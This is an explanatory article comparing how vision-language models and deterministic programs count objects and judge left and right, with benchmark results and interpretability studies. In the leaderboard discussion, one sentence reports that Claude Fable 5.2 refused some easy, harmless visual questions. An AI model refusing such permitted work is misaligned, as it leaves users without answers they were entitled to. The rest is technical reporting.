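# Counting and Spatial Reasoning: Vision-Language Models Compared with Deterministic Computation

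## How a vision-language model answers a spatial question, and how a program does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Claude, GPT and Gemini are VLMs, as are open models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Many of those questions are about number or place, such as how many mugs are on the desk or which of them are left of the laptop. A direct answer is one the model gives from the image alone, with no tools and no written record of the scene. OpenAI invites developers to ask its models about objects, shapes and colours in this way, and tells them to account for the models' limitations.

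An ordinary program can answer the same questions once something has turned the picture into a scene representation, which is an explicit record of the objects, their attributes and their positions. This record can be a table, graph, map or program. Counting a table's rows or comparing its coordinates is deterministic computation, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

A photograph of a desk can go down both routes. It measures 896 by 896 pixels and shows three mugs and a laptop.

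### From pixels to a word

Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes images at this size. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder also combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch on a mug's handle can also reflect the rest of the mug. The connector, the layers between the vision encoder and the language model, then pools the 4,096 vectors into 256 and converts them to the form in which the language model receives words. These 256 vectors, called visual tokens, are all that the language model receives of the image.

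Each visual token stands for 16 patches, a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and the squares don't follow the outlines of objects. A mug 100 pixels wide and 120 high can fall across six squares, and a single square can contain part of the mug and a corner of the laptop. Other models use smaller squares. Qwen3-VL merges four neighbouring vectors into one visual token, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its patches are 16 by 16 pixels, so each token covers a square of 32 by 32. The newer Qwen3.5 keeps the same patch size, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). Qwen3-VL also marks the horizontal and vertical position of every token. However, Trott points out in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that models that learn from captions can get by with information about which objects are present and little about where they are.

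The visual tokens then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The question follows as text. In Gemma 3, the visual tokens can use information from one another but not from a question that comes after the image, so their vectors are the same whether the question is about mugs or cables. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the answer, such as "three" for this desk or "seven" for a busier one.

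The model does not have to list the mugs or keep a tally at any step, and training does not require it to. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that a VLM learns by predicting text tokens, and that visual tokens do not count towards the loss, the error that training reduces. If the correct answer is "three", predicting that word lowers the loss however the network arrived at it.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for where the number forms in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They used 100 pairs of simple images, such as three black dots and the same layout with five. They ran the model on the five-dot image, copied its internal vectors at one layer into a run on the three-dot image, and checked whether the answer changed to five. Up to about layer 15, copying the vectors for the visual tokens changed the answer. After that, the effect moved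 to the last token of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. The correct number became the top candidate only in layers 27 and 28. So a quantity spread over many image positions ends up at a single text position shortly before the answer. The experiment does not show how the network adds up the count.

A VLM can still list the objects it counts if its prompt or training leads it to do so. Trott describes Molmo, an open model that counts by pointing at each object in turn, and the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on three kinds of counting task: direct, with boxes and with points. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, text produced before the final answer, which may contain a tally. The model itself generates every entry in such a list, and usually the total as well.

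Generation also adds chance to the answer, because the model normally samples each token at random in proportion to its probability. If "three" has a probability of 0.8 and "four" has 0.2, one run in five returns "four" for the same desk. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always take the most likely token. Answers from commercial services vary even then, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports this variation on a medical task. Five identical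 requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% accuracy, and the best and worst differed by 7.0 percentage points, or about three of the 43 clips.

### From pixels to a table

The other route starts with an open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that finds every object matching a phrase such as "mug" and returns a box around each. A segmenter instead returns a mask, the exact set of pixels an object covers. Che and colleagues chained a detector and a segmenter to mark the objects in their test images. A VLM can also locate objects. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how to work with the pixel coordinates that Claude returns for regions of an image.

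For the desk, the detector's output might be this table. Coordinates are in pixels from the top left corner of the photograph.

| Row | Label | Left edge | Top edge | Right edge | Bottom edge | Horizontal centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mug | 60 | 520 | 160 | 640 | 110 |
| 2 | mug | 250 | 500 | 340 | 610 | 295 |
| 3 | laptop | 300 | 330 | 620 | 620 | 460 |
| 4 | mug | 700 | 540 | 800 | 660 | 750 |

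Three lines of code answer both questions:

```
mugs = [o for o in objects if o.label == "mug"]
how_many = len(mugs)                                      # 3
left = [m.row for m in mugs if m.centre < laptop.centre]  # rows 1 and 2
```

The count is the number of rows with the label "mug". For the second question, the code compares horizontal centres. The values 110 and 295 are smaller than the laptop's 460, and 750 is larger. Longer programs chain such steps, for example filtering by colour before comparing and counting.

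The code decides whether a mug is "left of" the laptop by comparing their centres. A stricter rule would require the whole mug to lie to the left of the laptop's left edge. That rule would keep only row 1, because the mug in row 2 ends at 340 and the laptop begins at 300. Both rules are defensible. A reader can see the program's rule in one line of code and dispute it, but a direct answer from the model gives no sign of which rule, if any, the model followed.

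### Where each route can fail

To answer correctly, both a VLM and a program must perceive the objects, represent them, and compute the answer from the representation. The program handles these stages separately, with the detector, the table and the code. In a VLM, they correspond roughly to the vision encoder, the vectors that represent the scene, and the language-model layers that turn those vectors into a word, though nothing in a trained network enforces this division.

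Occlusion, where one object partly or wholly hides another, can cause a perception error. If the laptop's lid hides most of the mug in row 2, the detector may miss that mug, leaving three rows in the table, and the code then returns two mugs. If the detector finds everything but someone asks for the red mugs, the error is in the representation, because the table has no column for colour. Mixing coordinate scales is also a representation error. Qwen3-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 regardless of image size, so the laptop's left edge at pixel 300 becomes about 335, and a program that mixes the two scales compares the wrong numbers. Typing "greater than" instead of "less than" in the code is a computation error.

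Only the computation stage is deterministic in the sense used here, and it can still give a wrong answer. The detector is a learned model, and it may well miss the same mug every time it processes the same photograph. The code will then return the same wrong count, "two", every time.

A model can also repeat the same wrong answer across runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared repeated runs of six models on a path-tracing test whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they produced the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases. Running a model several times and taking the majority answer would not remove errors like these.

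Computing answers from recorded data seems to reduce the errors that vary from one run to the next. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents three times each on 226 questions about satellite images. Its six leading models were right in only one or two of the three passes on 13.7% of the mapping questions, compared with 4.6% of the questions whose answers were computed from recorded variables. The two groups contain different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

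One way to tell the stages apart is to give the model a perfect representation of the scene. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, a 2024 benchmark by Wang, Ming and colleagues, presented the same scenes as an image, as text, or as both. One task used a five-by-five grid of animals, with multiple-choice questions such as how many cells contain a rabbit. The language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% on the text version, and a VLM built on it scored 47.1% on the image. The 15-point gap suggests that the VLM had trouble seeing the grid. Seeing cannot explain the 38 points that Mistral-7B lost on the text version, since the text names the animal in every cell, and a few lines of code would have scored 100%. Both models are old and small, but the design shows that a written description of a scene helps only as far as the model reading it can count.

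Researchers can also use a probe, a small model trained to read a property, such as a count, from another model's internal vectors. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny VLM to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. Its training included text with up to 99 items but pictures with at most 49 stones. On pictures with 50 or more stones, the model's accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then trained a probe to decide whether each visual token contained a black stone, and added up the positive results. The sum was correct up to 120 stones, so perception had worked and the model had failed to turn the quantity into a number word. The probe and sum are in effect a small version of the program's method, which applies a learned detector to each cell and adds the results. Perception was easier in this setting because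 each stone filled exactly one patch. On Qwen3-VL-32B, with smaller boards, Pang and colleagues found some noise in perception too, but the largest failure was again in turning the quantity into a number word.

Researchers disagree about how much probe results prove. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained separate probes for the true count, the model's own answer and whether that answer was wrong, on four open models with one to eight billion parameters. Most types of probe recovered the true count well, often where the model had answered wrongly. Che and colleagues object that on such simple synthetic images a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything, so the model does not necessarily use a count that a probe can recover. El-Shangiti and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that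 accuracy rose when they pushed the model's internal vectors along the direction their probe had found, and fell when they pushed in random directions. This is evidence about what causes the model's answers, but the method cannot be used to correct them because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

*RepProbe* (2026) found that a linear probe again beat the models' own answers on videos of repeated actions. The answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count. This hints that models fall back on default numbers when they don't use the count information the probe can recover. When the test allowed only the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL defaulted to "fifteen".

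### Whose left?

The desk program relies on an unstated assumption that "left" means left from the camera's viewpoint. The viewpoint from which such words apply is called the frame of reference, and changing it can reverse the answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) gives the example of a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is to the left of the car from the woman's viewpoint, to the right from the car's own viewpoint (the one its driver would use), and behind the car from the viewpoint of the person looking at the picture. English speakers prefer this last reading when nobody specifies a frame.

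Everyday descriptions often leave out the frame of reference, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *AlloEgo-VLM* that existing VLMs then respond inconsistently. A program responds consistently, but its answer can still be wrong if it uses the wrong frame. If a colleague sits behind the desk, facing the camera, and asks which mugs are to the left of the laptop, the program has to reverse its comparison, which changes the answer from rows 1 and 2 to row 4. The table of boxes does not record where anyone sits or which way they face, so the program can only make that change if the information comes from another source.

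### Scoring the answers

The most common score is exact match, the share of questions on which the answer is completely right. For counts, mean absolute error (MAE) complements it: the average distance between the predicted and the true number. With N questions, true counts y and answers p,

exact match = (1/N) Σ 1[pᵢ = yᵢ]  and  MAE = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|,

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

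Models with the same mean absolute error (MAE) can have very different exact-match scores. Take four images with 3, 5, 8 and 10 objects. A model that answers 3, 5, 8 and 6 has an exact match of 75% and an MAE of 1. A model that answers 4, 6, 9 and 9 has the same MAE and an exact match of zero. Che and colleagues report a milder case of the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an exact match of 76% on black dots and 73% on photorealistic pictures, but its MAE was 0.25 on the dots and 0.79 on the pictures because its wrong answers on the pictures were further off. MAE also depends on how unusable answers are scored. Che and colleagues score an answer without a usable number as −1, so a vague reply about an image of ten objects adds an error of 11.

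Neither score measures whether a model would give the right answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test of easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and it runs each question six times. It reports single-try accuracy and the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. With c correct runs, that chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that is right in five of the six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83% on the question and an all-four score of 5/15, or 33%. For a program that runs on a fixed table, the two scores are equal because it is right in all six runs or in none.

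## How often the best models of late 2026 still fail easy visual questions

The best models of late 2026 answer almost every question in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, but each repeatedly gets some questions wrong. Google published the exam in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues put its 544 questions to 18 models, six times each, without tools such as web search or code.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or details while testing the same skill. Of these families, 79 include images and 57 are text only. In 12 families, the model must count objects in an image. Another 17 concern spatial relations, such as whether one object is inside, behind or on top of another.

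### How Google chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with model failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by narrow skill and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if ordinary people could solve it without special knowledge and a model's failure on it would look absurd. It also had to produce at least one error in 20 runs, four from each of five models that included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The variants had to pass a similar test with seven models.

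Four people then tried each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers dropped 64 of the 315 families because fewer than three people solved the original, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar flaws. People answered the remaining 136 originals correctly 90.8% of the time, and typically took a minute on the vision and spatial questions. A reviewer attributed all 50 wrong answers to human error.

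The best models' single-try accuracy is higher than that 90.8%, so they do not trail individual people on the exam as a whole. But the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. Across all 315 candidate originals, people did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematics (76%). The 18 models averaged 98% on the exam's mathematics originals and 83% on its vision originals. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the candidates and the final exam are different sets of questions. Counting objects was among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models.

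The exam contains only questions that some earlier model already failed, so its error rates do not apply to ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing, so the filter did not target them directly. Most of the image questions use pictures generated by Gemini, and photographs of real scenes may be easier or harder.

### Right once or right every time

The exam's all-four score is an example of pass^k, the chance that k runs drawn at random are all correct. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k is correct. With c correct runs out of n,

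pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

A wide gap between the two means that the model can answer a question but does not do so reliably.

If a model counts the mugs in a picture correctly in four runs out of six, its single-try accuracy is 67%. Any four of the six runs include at least two correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. Only one of the 15 possible sets of four has no errors, so pass^4 is 1/15, or 7%.

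The exam's main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family. It is the chance that 16 runs, four on each question, are all correct. A model that answers three questions correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, although 23 of its 24 answers are right. If it never answers the fourth question correctly, it scores zero for the family.

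The table gives results in per cent for the five models with the highest family pass^4, the best Claude model, and the lowest-ranked of the 18 models. All number columns except the first show family pass^4. "Vision" covers counting, colours, charts, arrows and text in images. "Spatial" covers positions, shapes and moving objects, and some of its questions are text-only.

| Model | Single try | All families | Vision | Spatial | Mathematics |
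|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 46.5 |

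The top five models are within about two points of each other on a single try and within 12 points on family pass^4. On the vision families alone, the range is 20 points. These category scores are imprecise because there are only 51 vision families and 27 spatial ones. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's vision score runs from 82% to 98%. Claude Fable 5.2's refusals and cut-off answers count as failures. Scoring them as correct would raise its overall score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

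Newer versions have closed much of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the vision families, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, up from 30.5% for Fable 5.1. All four models came out after the questions were complete, so the choice of test panel cannot explain these gains.

### What goes wrong

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify 1,492 wrong responses by cause, one for each combination of model and question. It attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon, used as a second judge, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

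In 173 of the 303 miscounts, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of all failures. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise.

"Perception" here means that the answer misdescribes the image. The judges saw only the written responses, so they could not tell whether the vision encoder had missed something. In Pang and colleagues' Go-board experiments, a probe could still recover the right number when the model miscounted, but a judge would probably have labeled those miscounts as perception errors too.

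More reasoning helps much less with images than with symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose by 42.4 points on mathematics, from 55.1% to 97.5%, but by only 3.1 points on vision, from 66.8% to 69.9%. Averaged over the 18 models, higher effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction, 13.1 on spatial reasoning and 1.9 on object counting, the smallest gain among the exam's 20 skills. One possible reason is that reasoning adds text to the context without changing the visual tokens.

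Reasoning does improve some models' vision scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% with maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash doubled its score, from 14.9% to 30.5%, when it used a small number of reasoning tokens instead of none, but high effort brought no further gain. For most of the leading models, however, more reasoning does not make counting reliable.

### Errors that recur and errors that vary

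GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single tries. If every run independently had that chance of success, 16 runs would all succeed with a probability of 0.978^16, or 70%. The model's actual family pass^4 is higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions and so affect only a few families.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are mostly on a few questions that it fails on practically every run. It answers 97.8% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, 97.9% at least once in four runs (pass@4), and 97.5% in all four (pass^4). The 2.1% missing from pass@4 corresponds to about 11 questions, and asking again barely helps with these. A vote over four runs can return the right answer only if at least one run contains it, so voting could raise the model's accuracy to 97.9% at best.

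Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the capability, because the top five all reach 100% on family pass@4. That measure is a low bar because it requires only one success in 16 runs spread over four different questions. A model can meet it without ever answering some of those questions correctly.

Weaker models vary more from run to run. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 68.7% on a single try, 83.6% on pass@4 and 52.6% on pass^4. A perfect method of choosing among four of its answers would raise its single-try score by about 15 points. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed in only some.

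A recurring error usually does not extend to the whole family of closely related questions. For the 12 highest-ranked models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 runs on that question failed. The other three questions together produced 11 failed runs.

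Models also tend to repeat their errors on other visual tasks. In the path-tracing test of *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, repeated runs of the same model largely got the same images right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL models reading screenshots misread the same screen elements across episodes far more often than they would if the errors were independent, even with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The excess over chance was much smaller for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family.

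If errors are specific to a model, a different model should catch more of them than a second run would. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested this on tasks in which models report what they see, such as counting objects and choosing where to click on a screen. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of its misses, while a cheaper second model caught 61% but flagged more items for checking. In dense synthetic scenes, combining three calls to the same model reduced the counting error by at most 23%. An extra call is therefore more useful when it goes to a different model, although this does not solve questions like the spatial variant that 15 of 18 models failed.

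### A harder set of easy questions

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, also appeared in November 2026, and models scored much lower on it. It contains 2,876 short-answer questions about images, 131 of them on counting. One question is how many eggs three trays can hold.

Their test of what people find easy was stricter than Google's. Three reviewers who had not seen any model's answers each had to answer a question correctly within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the image but not crop or enhance it. The question also had to be clear, have a single answer supported by the image alone, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. The researchers then ran models on the remaining questions and removed the ones the models already handled well.

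Eight models then had three tries at each question and were scored by pass@3, which counts a question as correct if any of the three answers is right and is therefore more lenient than single-try accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra also led on the counting questions, but with only 27.5%, or 36 of the 131. The eight models averaged 16.0% on counting, the lowest average of the benchmark's 21 skills. In an earlier round of the same evaluation, for 61.8% of the counting questions, none of the eight models gave a correct answer in three tries. GPT-6 Astra did better at following a line through an image (84.0%) than at judging orientation and changes of viewpoint (56.5%).

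Su and colleagues give examples of errors that recur across tries and errors that vary. One question asks which way a cartoon fox is looking. The fox faces the viewer but looks to the left, and four models each answered "toward the observer" on all three tries. Another question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, Qwen-3.8-Max answered 39, 34 and 28, and ByteDance's own Seed-Evolving answered 171, 150 and 150.

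Voting fails on the rings as well, even though the answers differ between runs. GPT-6 Astra's three answers have no majority and average 85, and Seed-Evolving's majority answer is 44 too high. Variation between runs helps voting only when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

The ring question also casts doubt on the human filter. Counting 106 rings of one shade within 60 seconds means finding nearly two per second, yet the protocol was supposed to remove questions that need extensive manual counting. Some counting items may be harder for people than the benchmark's rules suggest. Su and colleagues do not report an overall human score that could settle this.

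GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the questions on Google's exam correctly in one try, and 65.6% of those on ByteDance's HumanSightBench in at least one of three. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the questions. A question qualified for Google's exam if older models got it wrong even once in 20 runs, and 42% of the exam's questions have no image. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered from HumanSightBench, but do not state which models they used or where they set the threshold. Neither score therefore measures how often a model will miscount objects in an ordinary photograph. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader on Google's exam, was not among the eight models tested on HumanSightBench.

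A third benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), also found a wide gap. People scored 93.1% on its 522 questions, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. The questions are about images and videos and call for an inference, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Reviewers rejected questions that were ambiguous, that lacked a consensus answer or that a sharper crop of the image would settle. None of these criteria depends on a model failing, so selection is a less likely explanation for the gap. The questions test more than sight, but 53% of the failures the researchers analysed came from misreading something visible in the image. On questions about whether an action is possible or an object is within reach, the most common cause was misjudging size and fit.

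## Judging left, right and in front

A model's accuracy can depend on how a question is worded, even when the question is among the simplest spatial ones, such as whether one object is left of another. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* with TableTest, a set of 4,032 computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. The pictures show every pair of 64 objects, such as a blender and a cupcake, side by side in both orders. The study tested three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, each of which could name at least 96% of the objects when they appeared alone.

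The researchers then asked about left and right in eight ways. A and B stand for the names of the two objects, and the numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge "A is to the left of B" true or false | 50 | 86 | 95 |
| Pick a true statement from four | 16 | 86 | 84 |
| Pick a false statement from four | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" | 51 | 98 | 85 |
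| The same question with "inside of" added | 31 | 97 | 90 |
| Fill in "The … is to the left of the …" | 36 | 26 | 39 |
| Fill in "The … is on the left side of the table" | 47 | 88 | 89 |
| Fill in "A is to the … of B" | 52 | 74 | 84 |

Guessing would score 50% on each of the first four tasks. Llama 3.2 answered 98% of the direct questions correctly, but it was right only 44% of the time when it had to pick a false statement about the same pictures.

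Accuracy also differed between wordings with the same meaning. When A was on the left, the three models together answered "Is A to the left of or to the right of B?" correctly 89% of the time, but 66% when the two options were reversed. On the last task in the table, InstructBLIP was right 92% of the time when the sentence began with the left-hand object and 12% when it began with the right-hand one, as if it nearly always filled in "left". Idefics2 had the opposite bias, scoring 76% and 93% respectively.

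As a control, Khemlani and colleagues replaced each picture with two sentences saying which object was on which side of the table. Llama 3.2 and Idefics2 then scored at least 85% on all eight tasks, including picking a false statement, so both could handle the wording. Llama 3.2 could also see the arrangement, as its 98% score shows, but it failed when it had to do both together. A program that stores the horizontal centres of the two objects makes the same comparison for all eight tasks, so its answers can't contradict one another.

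Two benchmarks from 2023 had already shown this weakness. *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, used 820 photographs of paired household objects, and the best model chose the right caption out of four 48% of the time. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (VSR), by Liu, Emerson and Collier, covered 66 spatial relations in natural photographs.

Newer open models do much better on plain questions. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the 383 left-or-right questions of CV-Bench, a 2024 benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 93.2% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 90.1%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B managed only 73.1%.

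### Why matching captions teaches little about position

Many VLMs take their vision encoder from a model trained to match images with captions. The best known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a single vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks on batches of captioned images so that each image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to the other captions' vectors.

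If one caption in a training batch is "a dog to the left of a sofa" and the others describe beaches, cars and birthday cakes, detecting a dog and a sofa is enough to pick the right caption. Ignoring "to the left of" therefore doesn't increase the loss. The phrase would matter only if the batch also contained a dog to the right of a sofa. Khemlani and colleagues add that captions rarely mention relations, and that "left" in a caption can be ambiguous about the frame of reference.

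Adding more such captions did not help in *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026), which suggests that their shortage is not the whole explanation. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation, up to 100%. Left-right accuracy averaged 50.0%, which is chance, and did not rise with the share. Making the captions false half the time made no detectable difference. The text vectors for "left" and "right" remained almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. Adding each picture's left-right counterpart to its batch gave accuracies of 47% to 53% over three runs.

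Caption matching can teach models to tell left from right when the scenes are simple. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) reports that small CLIP-style models learn the relation from artificial one-dimensional scenes and generalise to pairs of objects that were not in the training data. With natural photographs, models don't seem to need the relation, because there are so many easier ways to tell captions apart.

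### What flattening does to the grid

The second proposed cause lies in how the image enters the language model. A language model receives its input as a sequence, so many VLMs read out the grid of visual tokens row by row. With rows and columns numbered from 0 in a 24 by 24 grid, the token in row r and column c gets the position

p = 24r + c.

The token in row 10, column 5 is at position 245. Its right-hand neighbour is at 246, but the token directly below it is at 269, because each row has 24 tokens. The last token of row 10 and the first of row 11 have adjacent positions, 263 and 264, although they are at opposite edges of the picture. *HoPE* (2025) proves that for any image W tokens wide, a vertical distance of 1 becomes W. *C^2ROPE* (2026) calls this a loss of continuity along columns.

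This matters because of rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use. RoPE rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention between two tokens depends on how far apart they are in the sequence. The two-dimensional version, 2D-RoPE, uses the row and the column separately, which makes both neighbours 1 apart again. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) uses an idealised case of two objects, each one patch in size, to show how an encoder with 2D-RoPE can tell opposite directions apart.

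Flattening preserves each position's row and column, since dividing the position by 24 gives the row and the remainder gives the column, but the model would have to learn that arithmetic. Under this account, models should also have more trouble with above and below than with left and right, because horizontal neighbours stay adjacent. Cui and colleagues' results don't show that pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.5% on above-below questions and 90.1% on left-right ones, while InternVL3-2B scored 78.3% and 72.1%.

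In *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested both proposed causes in one experiment. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open seven-billion-parameter VLM that connects a CLIP encoder to a language model. They replaced the encoder with SigLIP, SigLIP2 or AIMv2, kept the language model and training recipe the same, and trained each version with and without 2D-RoPE. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are later caption-matching encoders, and SigLIP2 has some extra training on local detail. AIMv2 learns by generating image patches and text, so every patch contributes to its training.

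The table shows scores on three of their seven benchmarks, in per cent. VSR consists of true-or-false statements, so guessing scores about 50%. CV-Bench 2D tests both spatial relations and counting, while CountBenchQA tests only counting.

| Encoder | VSR | VSR with 2D-RoPE | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 2D with 2D-RoPE | CountBenchQA | CountBenchQA with 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 29.0 |
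| SigLIP | 54.9 | 57.7 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 58.1 | 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 73.9 | 71.9 |

With all four encoders, two-dimensional positions raised the VSR score, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and lowered the counting score, by 2 to 18 points. Even the best VSR result, 60.3%, is not far above guessing. These results are consistent with Alam and colleagues' conclusion that 2D positions help in some cases but do not solve the problem.

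The paper's other conclusion, that the choice of encoder dominates spatial performance, holds more for counting than for relations. AIMv2 beat CLIP by 27 points on CountBenchQA but by only 0.4 on VSR. In the paper's text, AIMv2 has the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D, but in its table the CLIP version scores 49.0% and AIMv2 46.6%. All the retrained versions used small images, 256 by 256 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL reached 89.1% on VSR in the same study, but it differs from LLaVA in training data and much else, so its score can't be attributed to any one difference.

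It is also unclear where 2D position information is lost. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* locates the loss in the attention that combines image and text, while the team's companion paper, *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), locates it in the image encoder.

The later experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column numbers that the vision encoder attaches to the image patches. If the desk photograph is 64 patches wide, a mug in column 7 gets the number 56 and the laptop in column 32 gets 31, so the mug's number now places it on the right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the same answer as it gives for an actually flipped picture on 93.2% of the left-right questions, compared with 8.6% when the column numbers were unchanged. With mirrored numbers, the match was 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and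 84.3% for InternVL3-2B.

Disruption explains part of this, since there are only two options and any disturbance that changes an answer reverses it. Shifting the columns by half the picture's width also changed about four in five answers. But the share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when a random reshuffle reversed the order of the two objects than when the reshuffle preserved that order. The order in the encoder's numbering therefore carries some of the information about direction.

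Mirroring either the column numbers inside the language model or the order of the visual tokens changed fewer than 3% of the answers. The column-number test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because those numbers barely affect its rotation angles, but InternVL3-2B gave the same result with much larger changes in angle. Removing the horizontal positions from the encoder reduced left-right accuracy to between 48% and 50% in three models.

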